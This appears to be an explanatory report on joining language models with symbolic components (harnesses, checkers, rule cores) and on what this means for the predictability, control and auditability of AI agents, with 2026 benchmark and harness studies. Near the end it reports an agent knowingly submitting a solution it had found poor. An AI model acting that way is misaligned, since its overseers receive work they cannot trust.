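# Language models as components of AGI systems, and what this means for reliability and control

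## What does it mean to make a language model one part of a larger system?

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can use an LLM by itself or build it into a larger system in which explicit rules, logic, programs or stored facts do part of the work. The explicit part, which a person can read, is called the symbolic layer. A system that divides its work between this layer and a language model is called a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will need a hybrid design, and that it would also make AI easier to predict, steer and audit. Others expect hand-built structure to add little, or expect stronger models to take over its work.

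### The parts and the goal

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write this as a distribution P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are plausible. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment,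 notes that improvements come increasingly from this later stage. People who build on a model cannot read its reasons directly from its weights. The model also stores nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to supply any earlier information the model needs.

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, represents knowledge as statements that people can read. It combines facts and rules with an inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from them by fixed rules of inference. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn the furnace on. The medical program MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules. Filling such systems with knowledge took a lot of work, and they tended to fail outside the domain they were built for.

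Rules also don't determine which one to apply when several match. Sumers and colleagues show this with a program that divides by five using three rules for rewriting a row of strokes. The rule that removes five strokes comes before the rule that halts, so eleven strokes yield 2 remainder 1. If the halting rule came first, the program would stop at once with 0 remainder 11. Inference control, the choice of which reasoning step to take next, therefore matters as much as the rules.

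A cognitive architecture is an attempt at one fixed design for a whole mind. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines it as the memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an agent that stay the same whatever the task. The builder of a particular agent then adds knowledge to this fixed structure. Researchers have used Soar, one of the oldest examples, since 1983. It has a working memory for the current situation and goals, and separate long-term memories for skills, facts and past experiences.

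*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) uses a toy task, building a tower of blocks, to show how Soar picks an action. One rule proposes moving any uncovered block from its stack onto the table. Another rejects the move if the block already belongs to the tower. A fixed decision procedure then chooses among the remaining proposals, and a further rule turns the choice into a command to the agent's arm. If no proposal remains, or several tie, Soar registers an impasse and opens a subproblem to find the missing knowledge. Architectures of this type spread into robotics, military simulation and tutoring software, but later became less popular. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the architectures working only in domains that logic could describe and needing many rules written in advance.

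The goal of AGI is harder to define than any of the parts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as "a family of related concepts" and lists eight. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A third compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 per cent on that measure. Yet Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers even the first large language models to have been general already. On this view, generality and level of ability are separate scales, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Ben Goertzel, who helped found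 the field and whose OpenCog Hyperon project builds on symbolic knowledge, told Musser that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still lacks a creative spark.

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at Astra's launch in September 2026. He then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. This report uses the term broadly to mean AI that can learn and act across most tasks that people can do. This definition doesn't specify what the system consists of, so a single large model and a hybrid could both qualify.

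### Ways of joining them

Researchers have classified ways of combining neural networks with symbolic AI since at least 2005, and in 2023 two papers discussed combining language models with cognitive architectures. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) started from research on cognitive architectures. They rated language models as strong on language and world knowledge, and cognitive architectures as strong on reasoning, memory management and consistency. These ratings were their own judgements of 2023 models, which developers had not yet trained to reason at length.

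Romero and colleagues described three families of design, using a phone assistant for people with visual impairments as their example. In the modular family, a language model replaces or supports components of the architecture, or the architecture supplies material to the model. In the agency family, many small specialists, some of them language models and some symbolic programs, compete for attention and form coalitions. The neuro-symbolic family has two levels, with explicit rules above and a language model below. When the model's suggestion works, the system saves it as a rule, such as choosing bus routes with fewer changes when it is snowing. The system broadens the rule after later successes, perhaps to include rain, and narrows it after failures. The paper illustrates these designs with sample exchanges but does not measure their performance.

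Its most useful distinction concerns which part "retains control of execution". Suppose a passenger asks for the next bus downtown. In one modular design, the model runs the process and drafts a search for "downtown". The architecture looks up stored information, finds that today is Saturday and that this passenger goes to a downtown gym at weekends, and adds "gym" to the model's next prompt. This hint does not determine the model's output. In another design, the architecture runs the process and the model translates speech or pictures into symbols, and symbols back into speech. The translation can introduce errors. When Romero and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a street with a clock tower in the background, its symbols placed the tower to the left of the street, a detail that was not in the description.

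Sumers and colleagues started with agents that people had already built around language models. They compared a language model to a symbolic rule that rewrites one string of text as another, except that the model assigns probabilities to a huge range of possible continuations and nobody can read its rules. If the two are alike, the methods once used to organize thousands of symbolic rules might also help control a language model. Their framework therefore gives an agent separate memories, a defined list of permitted actions and a repeating cycle in which it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The agent's knowledge is split between its program code, which is readable but brittle and covers only situations its designer foresaw, and the model's weights, which are flexible but opaque. Sumers and colleagues advised designers to use code sparingly, for general procedures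 that make up for the model's weaknesses. They were stricter about what an agent may change. In their example, a shopping assistant can record its dealings with customers but can only read the stock list and its own code.

Both classifications are finer than most questions about reliability require. For those it matters chiefly which part chooses the next step and which part has the last word on an action, and four arrangements cover most of the ground:

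- The model alone. Text goes in, an answer comes out, and the surrounding program acts on the answer as it stands.
- The model in charge, calling symbolic tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes the model in this role as a "general purpose cognitive controller". The tools may be searches, calculators or, in *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (2025), decision trees, which are chains of simple tests that end in a verdict. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also belongs here.
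- A symbolic core in charge, calling the model. A program with explicit rules runs the process and uses the model for particular jobs, such as reading a message.
- The model proposing while a checker decides. A checker is a program that tests an answer or action against a specification, a precise statement of what it must satisfy. In *Managing the Stochastic* (2025), a design for software engineering, a workflow written by people calls the model at each step and a checker examines the output. A pass moves the work on, a failure that looks mendable goes back to the model with the reason attached, and a fatal one goes up for outside help.

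All four need a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools, keeps its records and limits its actions. When the model is used alone, the harness may do little more than pass text to the model and return its output.

### One refund, four designs

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to decide refunds under a short written policy:

- A customer who returns an unused item within 30 days of delivery gets the full price back.
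- A customer with a faulty item gets the full price back within 365 days of delivery.
- Personalised items qualify only if they are faulty.
- A member of staff must approve any refund above $500.

A customer writes to the shop 41 days after receiving a $180 coffee grinder, saying that it worked twice and now only hums. The shop's records contain the date and the price, but the only evidence of a fault is the customer's message, and the policy does not define "faulty".

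With the model alone, the harness puts the policy, the order record and the message into one prompt. The model writes a reply that includes an amount, and the harness pays it. This will often work, and it handles "only hums" although nobody planned for the phrase. But the model counts the days, chooses the clause and judges the fault in the same stream of predicted tokens. Both the policy and a long, moving letter from a customer who has no claim are text that shifts the probabilities of those tokens.

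When the model is in charge of tools, the harness gives it access to an order lookup, a payment function and a small program that encodes the policy. The model looks up the order and then calls the policy program with the entries "41 days, used, faulty, not personalised, $180". The program returns "full refund, under the clause on faulty items". The arithmetic and the choice of clause are now exact. But the model still supplied the word "faulty", and nothing ensures that it calls the policy program. On another run it might go straight to the payment function, or make the payment even after the policy program returns a refusal.

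A symbolic core removes that freedom. The rule program opens the case, fetches the order and finds that the 30-day clause no longer applies. The clause on faulty items might, so the core asks the model whether the customer's message reports a fault, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". It answers "yes", the rules yield a refund of $180, and the core pays it. The core then calls the model again to write a courteous letter. The model never has access to the payment function. The drawback is that the rules don't cover every request. Suppose a customer writes that the grinder was a present for someone who has since died, and asks the shop to make an exception. No rule applies, a situation similar to an impasse in Soar, so the core can either refuse the request or pass it to a member of staff.

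In the last design, the model reads everything, works in any order and submits a proposal: refund $180, ground "faulty item", evidence "only hums". The checker tests whether the amount matches the price, whether 41 is at most 365, whether the quoted words appear in the customer's message, and whether a refund of this size needs approval. If every test passes, the harness pays. If one fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, and after a set number of failures a person takes over. The model can respond thoughtfully to an unusual letter, and the tests apply however it reached its proposal. But they cover only what passes through the checker. Refusals move no money, so a shop that checks only payments has no protection against a model that wrongly rejects valid claims.

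Working systems mix these designs. For example, a model may control the whole system except that a separate checker reviews its payments. In every version above, the language model still infers "faulty" from "it only hums".

### Three benefits that can come apart

People who favour a symbolic layer commonly expect it to bring predictability, inference control and auditability. Predictability is how well one can say in advance what a system will and will not do. Inference control, as in the division example, is control over which steps the system takes while it runs. Auditability is how well a person can establish afterwards what the system did and what caused it. A system could easily have one of these properties without the others, so they are better treated separately than as a single property called transparency.

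If the checker's tests are correct and every payment passes through it, the shop knows in advance that no refund will exceed the price paid. This makes the system more predictable, though not fully. It gives no control over inference, since the model may reach its proposals by any route. It also doesn't help an auditor if the harness discards rejected proposals, because then nobody can find out why one customer's refund took three attempts.

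When a model is in charge of tools and the log is complete, staff can trace an error after it happens, but they can't predict it. For example, they can see that the agent called the policy program with the entry "not faulty" for a grinder that only hums, and that this entry led to the wrongful refusal. The audit is still incomplete, because the log shows which entry the model supplied, but the reason for that entry is somewhere in the weights.

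With the symbolic core, people have fixed the order of every step in the refund procedure, so inference control over it is as tight as it can be. But the outcome of a borderline case still depends on one answer from the model, and Romero and colleagues warn that such answers vary, sometimes remarkably, even when the prompt is identical. Two customers with the same complaint could go through the same steps and get different decisions. Romero and colleagues also warn of cascades, in which symbolic components take a model's error as input and build on it.

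Removing the language model would not guarantee predictability either. Sumers and colleagues note that rewriting rules as simple as those in the division program are Turing complete, which means that enough of them together can carry out any computation a computer can. A result of Alan Turing's implies that no general method can tell, for every such set of rules and every input, whether the process will ever stop. A person could read every rule and replay every step afterwards, yet still be unable to say beforehand what the system would do. The refund policy avoids this problem because it is short and contains no loops, but a symbolic layer large enough to serve a general intelligence might have neither advantage.

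## Why might a language model alone not be enough for general intelligence?

People who argue for adding other parts to a language model usually point to something the model seems to lack, such as a way to check whether its statements are true, reliable reasoning over many steps, or a memory of its own past. Researchers made the best-known of these arguments in 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Some of these arguments included predictions that can be checked against the models of 2026. Other researchers accept that models have gaps but doubt that hand-built structure is the way to fill them.

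### Plausible text and true statements

A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, traced many failings of that year's chatbots to this training goal. If the training text often mentions something true and relevant, the model will probably produce it. If not, the most likely continuation may be a false statement that resembles the training text, and the procedure does not distinguish between the two cases. One user asked ChatGPT for works on the mathematics of lists and received five titles with authors and links, none of them real. Goertzel thought the models' poems and advertisements were dull for the same reason, since the most likely phrase is rarely the most interesting.

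Goertzel argued that language models store knowledge as a huge collection of special cases, with weights that determine which past case bears on the present one. He conceded that networks can sometimes learn something more abstract. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board to it, and later found that its internal states encoded which squares held which pieces. But an Othello board is small, and the training games covered it thoroughly. Text covers the real world much less evenly, so Goertzel expected training on text to produce a patchwork of partial world models that didn't quite agree with one another. As a sign of this, he noted that ChatGPT could often explain how to solve a type of equation and then fail to solve a particular one.

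Goertzel also listed parts of a human mind that the models didn't have, including a lasting memory of events, goals that develop over time and a way to observe their own recent behaviour. In one exchange, GPT-4 kept giving wrong factors for a large number without concluding that it couldn't factor numbers of that size. Goertzel still wanted to use language models, but with other components storing the central knowledge and controlling the system.

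Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, started from what a trustworthy general AI would have to do. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a four-decade project to write down common sense in formal logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of purely neural AI. They set 16 requirements:

- Five are ways of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation, and weighing arguments for and against.
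- Four concern the meaning and standing of statements. The system must distinguish "every Swede has a king" (the same king) from "every Swede has a mother" (usually a different one), follow nested attitudes such as what one government hopes another believes, withdraw conclusions when new information arrives, and keep track of the context in which a statement holds.
- Two concern minds. The system needs a good model of what other people know, and of what it knows itself.
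- Two concern accountability: explaining any answer down to the source of each fact, and following ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect.
- Three are practical: enough speed, enough command of language and the physical world for the task, and broad knowledge.

Lenat and Marcus judged that the models of 2023 struggled with most of these. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

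A small example shows how Cyc works. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. Cyc combines this description with general rules: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. The inference engine assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps is the explanation, and each rule in it has a recorded source. A well-chosen rule can also replace many facts. Recording that moose are not mice, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take around 100 million statements. Cyc instead uses one rule that treats any two biological groups as separate unless one falls within the other.

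Building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work, and speed was a constant problem. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. It also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat's team eventually switched it off after more than a million queries in a row timed out. Outside researchers have had little chance to test Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up to the 16 requirements, notes that the system is closed and suggests this as a reason for its lukewarm reception.

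Lenat and Marcus didn't think Cyc was enough by itself either. They acknowledged that its knowledge was often too sparse and its command of English weaker than a chatbot's. They therefore proposed that Cyc should test a language model's statements and supply explanations, while the model drafted new rules for Cyc. In their own trial, however, GPT-3 had trouble writing in Cyc's language. They asked it to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it had the date, instead of the person, touching the object.

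### Errors over many steps

Goertzel's most specific prediction, offered as a strong intuition, was that no variation on the transformer, the type of network behind these models, would reach the level of PhD research in complex reasoning. He argued that each step in a long chain of reasoning has some chance of being nonsense, and that one bad step usually makes everything after it useless. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a 100-step argument is right about 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-step argument less than 1 per cent. Goertzel also cited an experiment in which GPT-3 usually made correct single deductions but didn't systematically explore the alternatives when several valid steps were available.

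d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, explains the accumulation of errors by the kind of calculation that neural networks do. Their internal values are continuous, so each step is an approximation and small deviations can build up. Symbolic rules are discrete. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, a program can follow the chain to any length without the result becoming less exact. His example of a question with two steps is to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The system must first find that Stevie Wonder sang it and then look up his mother.

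D'Avila Garcez proposes training a network a little, extracting rules from it, reasoning with those rules, putting the results back into the network and repeating. For example, a network might learn from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If researchers can extract the rule that X is greater than Z whenever X is greater than Y and Y is greater than Z, they can apply it to towers of any height and to numbers, which the network never saw. The difficult step is extracting the rules and measuring how closely they match the network's behaviour, a task he calls daunting, if not impossible, for networks as large as language models.

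Errors can also build up with exact rules if the rules are only usually true, as most common-sense rules are. If six rules each hold in 95 per cent of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all six hold together in only about 74 per cent. Lenat and Marcus themselves warn that long chains of logic can go wrong in this way. To deal with this, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, a rule that people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque at home outranks a rule that Spaniards speak Spanish.

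Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list six limits of neural networks: weak structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data, difficulty absorbing expert knowledge, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and failure when conditions differ from those in training. They base their case for a separate solver on the nature of logical inference, in which a valid argument stays valid when the names in it are changed. Yet d'Avila Garcez cites tests in which changing only the naming convention sharply affected how well language models reasoned. Belle and Marcus think it plausible that models excel at familiar tasks but struggle with slight variations, and they infer that a solver distinct from the language model is "unavoidable". They add that combining the two is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

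The argument for pairing a language model with a solver mixes two claims. One is that models can't reason well enough without a solver, which better models could refute. The other is that models don't guarantee that their outputs satisfy a constraint, since an output that violates it may still have some probability. Better training can make violations rarer, but it doesn't by itself prove that they won't occur.

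### Intuition without deliberation

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Sun (2024) drew on psychology to argue for a second component alongside the language model. Dual-process theories divide human thought into implicit processes, such as intuition, and explicit ones, such as working through a proof. Sun matched language models with the implicit side because he thought that they, like intuition, grow out of repeated experience, rely on similarity and statistical patterns, and don't follow strict rules.

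The experiments Sun collected support at least a resemblance between language models and people. Colour similarity judgements from a model trained only on text had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 with people's judgements. Another model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. But educated people can set believability aside when they need to, for instance when proving a theorem. Sun saw no sign that the models of the time could follow rules as rigorously. His architecture, Clarion, therefore pairs a neural level with a symbolic level in each of its subsystems, and he suggested using language models for the neural level.

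Asked whether larger models might eventually master all symbolic reasoning, Sun answered "maybe". He recalled the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition. IBM's Deep Blue later did, largely through brute calculation. Developers have since trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This blurs Sun's division, because the steps are explicit but the same network produces them.

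Sun would keep symbolic reasoning in a separate component even if a language model could do everything, so that people could follow, explain and control what the system does. This argument depends on whether a separate component delivers those benefits, so no gain in the model's ability can refute it.

### What researchers thought in 2025

Many AI researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76 per cent answered that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, as van der Weij noted on the web forum LessWrong. The survey received 475 responses. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and around a fifth were students.

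Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the survey as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough, which is narrower than the question about scaling. Someone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of neural network, without symbols, could also have answered "very unlikely" to the scaling question. The panel behind the report had several kinds of gaps in mind. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past episodes, and a symbolic layer is only one possible way to fill these gaps.

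The survey's section on reasoning, which slightly over 55 per cent of respondents took, did ask about symbolic techniques. Of these respondents, 61.8 per cent thought that such techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, while 38.2 per cent put the minimum share at a quarter or less. It is hard to say what that share measures, since a short proof checker may matter more to a system than a million stored facts. The responses also date from March 2025 or earlier, before any of the models that now provide the best test of those opinions.

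### The predictions against the models of 2026

Goertzel's prediction about complex reasoning has failed in mathematics, where models were already improving when he wrote. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord posed a puzzle that GPT-4 couldn't solve: find an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime number works, because a false condition implies anything. Goertzel reported that by September, GPT-4 with a code tool gave the right answer. The best systems of 2023 scored no more than 36 per cent on a set of university-level science problems.

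Three years later, AI systems are settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described the AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released that month. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Most of these were not lucky finds of a single counterexample, and among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results than of human results over the past decade.

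Goertzel included systems with added tools among the language models he was criticising, provided that the model coordinated the rest and contributed most of the intelligence. His definitions therefore leave little room for counting these systems as hybrids because they can use other software, including proof checkers. His prediction would hold only if the new models turned out to have a radically different architecture. The calculation with pⁿ was correct, but it assumed that errors go uncorrected. A system that rereads its work, abandons a bad route or gets a draft back from a checker can repair a faulty step before building on it.

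Success in mathematics doesn't establish generality. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, September 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The society, which is behind the field's main conference, was responding to Brockman's talk of an AGI era and a statement by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "AGI has arrived". Neither of them had named a definition or a test.

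The scores the society collected are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness.

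Older proposals, such as Alan Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do the jobs people do for pay, and a test in which a robot has to make coffee, are harder to apply. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and suggested that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, but the society found no generally accepted test for AGI. It also warned against adding together the abilities of different systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while Astra formalised and verified it.

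Goertzel's complaint about plausible falsehoods has held up better than his prediction about reasoning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed at 59 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October the firm had found rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

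The spread from 4 to 59 per cent among leading language models counts against a purely architectural explanation, because such a wide range would be unlikely if training on likely text made guessing unavoidable. Goertzel allowed that developers might partly solve the problem without a new architecture, and this seems to be happening. However, a low rate shows only that a model tends to decline to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, and such a model could still answer fewer questions correctly than its rivals.

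Language models also fall short on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

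These failings resemble two items on Goertzel's list, a lack of originality and a poor grasp of one's own performance. They don't show that the missing ingredient is symbolic. It is hard to write a rule for what makes a finding important, and Epoch's staff had to judge the work themselves. Lasting memory still depends on the harness, and Lenat and Marcus's requirement for explanation is largely unmet. A model can write a convincing justification for an answer, but its weights don't record where each piece of knowledge came from.

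### The case against added structure

Even if language models lack an ability that general intelligence needs, it doesn't follow that people should build it in by hand. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly made this mistake. Programs with human knowledge built in improved quickly and then reached a limit. General methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook them in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is partly because computing power keeps getting cheaper, while experts have to spend more time whenever they add knowledge by hand.

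Cyc fits this pattern closely. Its developers entered tens of millions of statements by hand, and when Cycorp, the company behind it, tried larger teams, total productivity generally fell. Language models learned much everyday knowledge from text people wrote for other purposes. In 2025 Sutton applied the lesson to hybrids, saying that adding a hand-made symbolic element was probably a mistake.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts on more technical grounds that symbols fit the way these networks learn. Training works by making many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that slightly reduces the error. If a rule either applies or doesn't, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves its result the same, so training has no such direction to follow. But LeCun also called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI in 2023, and he favours a different neural architecture.

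Belle and Marcus describe systems that get around this difficulty by replacing "true" and "false" with probabilities or degrees of truth, so that training can adjust the network through the logic. They acknowledge that a network trained this way to satisfy a logical constraint may still violate it afterwards. A solver that runs as a separate program avoids the difficulty because training doesn't have to pass through it. The network only has to learn when to call the solver and what to send it.

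The main reply to Sutton is that some symbolic methods also improve with computing power. His essay names two general methods that scale well, learning and search, and search needs some way to recognise success. If a model finds a valid proof in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. Without a proof checker, somebody would have to find the valid proof among hundreds of invalid ones. A checker's rules are general and fairly short, and people don't have to extend them for each new theorem. Sutton's argument is therefore much stronger against a hand-written store of common sense than against a proof checker.

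Some evidence supports this reply. *REASON* (2026), a paper on speeding up hybrid systems, reports that hybrids were more accurate than single language models of similar size on reasoning, mathematics and question answering, and that smaller hybrids matched or beat much larger commercial models. One of its examples is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests additions to a geometry problem and a symbolic engine works out what follows. AlphaGeometry was more than twice as efficient on mathematical tasks as language models that reason in text. But it handles only geometry, where the rules are complete and exact. Epoch's research tasks have no comparable checker, so extra attempts at them produce more drafts for a person to judge.

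## In today's strongest agents, how much is due to the model and how much to the program around it?

Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code became a test case for hybrid AI in 2026, after its source code leaked. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved the agent was neurosymbolic. He pointed to a component named print.ts, which has 3,167 lines of code and 486 branch points, where the program takes one path or another depending on a condition. These conditions are nested up to 12 levels deep. He described the component as a large IF-THEN structure that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He thought Anthropic had written it because a language model alone is too erratic for work that requires exact pattern matching. He believed this design, rather than scaling, made Claude Code better.

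The leak revealed what the program contains, but not how much those contents add to the agent's ability, which experiments can investigate.

### Symbolic AI or ordinary software?

The harness of a programming agent works in a loop. Suppose somebody asks the agent to repair a failing test:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and the conversation so far.
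2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with text. Part of the reply may be a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a certain file.
3. The harness reads the request, looks up the tool and checks whether the agent may use it.
4. It runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
5. It calls the model again, and continues until the model replies without requesting a tool or the agent reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.
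6. If the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness drops the oldest part or asks the model for a summary.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The model may name a tool that doesn't exist, the connection may fail, or the user may interrupt halfway. A commercial product needs branches in its code for all such cases, so having hundreds of them is unsurprising.

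There is a reasonable case for calling this code symbolic. People can read it, it gives the same result under the same conditions, and it can block a tool request regardless of what the model writes. Symbolic AI has also included rules as simple as the one for the thermostat.

But by this definition a payroll program is also symbolic AI, and nearly every chatbot has been a hybrid. A commenter on Marcus's essay made a similar point, recalling that OpenAI used simple string matching to screen what GPT-3 wrote. If that counts, hybrids were common years before Claude Code, so it can't mark when the field changed direction.

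MYCIN's rules were about infections and led to conclusions about a patient, whereas a branch that retries a failed connection contains no knowledge about the failing test and draws no conclusion about it. Marcus has a stronger argument when he counts running code as symbolic work, because when an agent runs a test suite or writes a short program to search thousands of files, an exact procedure computes something about the task itself. He also concedes in a footnote that the symbolic part of Claude Code is "a mess", and he regards neurosymbolic AI as only a first step toward systems with explicit knowledge and models of the world.

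### The same model in different harnesses

If the branching code accounted for Claude Code's strength, the same model should do worse in a simpler harness. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, tested this in February 2026. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for an agent to complete it in about half of its attempts. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a minimal loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in METR's own harness, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

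METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data to see how much they depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat the minimal loop in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. The second result favours Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial harnesses sometimes made the models behave oddly. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People normally check in and reply when using these harnesses, so the harnesses may work better than METR's tests suggest, since those run without human input. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result.

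METR's finding counts against Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is good, at least for these two models. Adding machinery to a minimal loop made no measurable difference. But the minimal loop is also a harness, so the finding doesn't show that a model can work without one.

The choice of harness can still affect how many tokens an agent uses and how it fails. In a 2026 conference paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own way of failing, which was the same for both models. With Goose, failures came mostly from faulty reasoning. With OpenHands, the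 agents tended to fail at verifying their work or to run out of turns, and with OpenCode they sat in idle loops until time ran out. Knowing the harness therefore makes it possible to partly predict how an agent will fail, even if its success rate depends mainly on the model.

Other tasks show larger differences in success. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses across five models on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first was a simple loop. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in the simple loop and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs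 affected by a software fault at Anthropic, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures.

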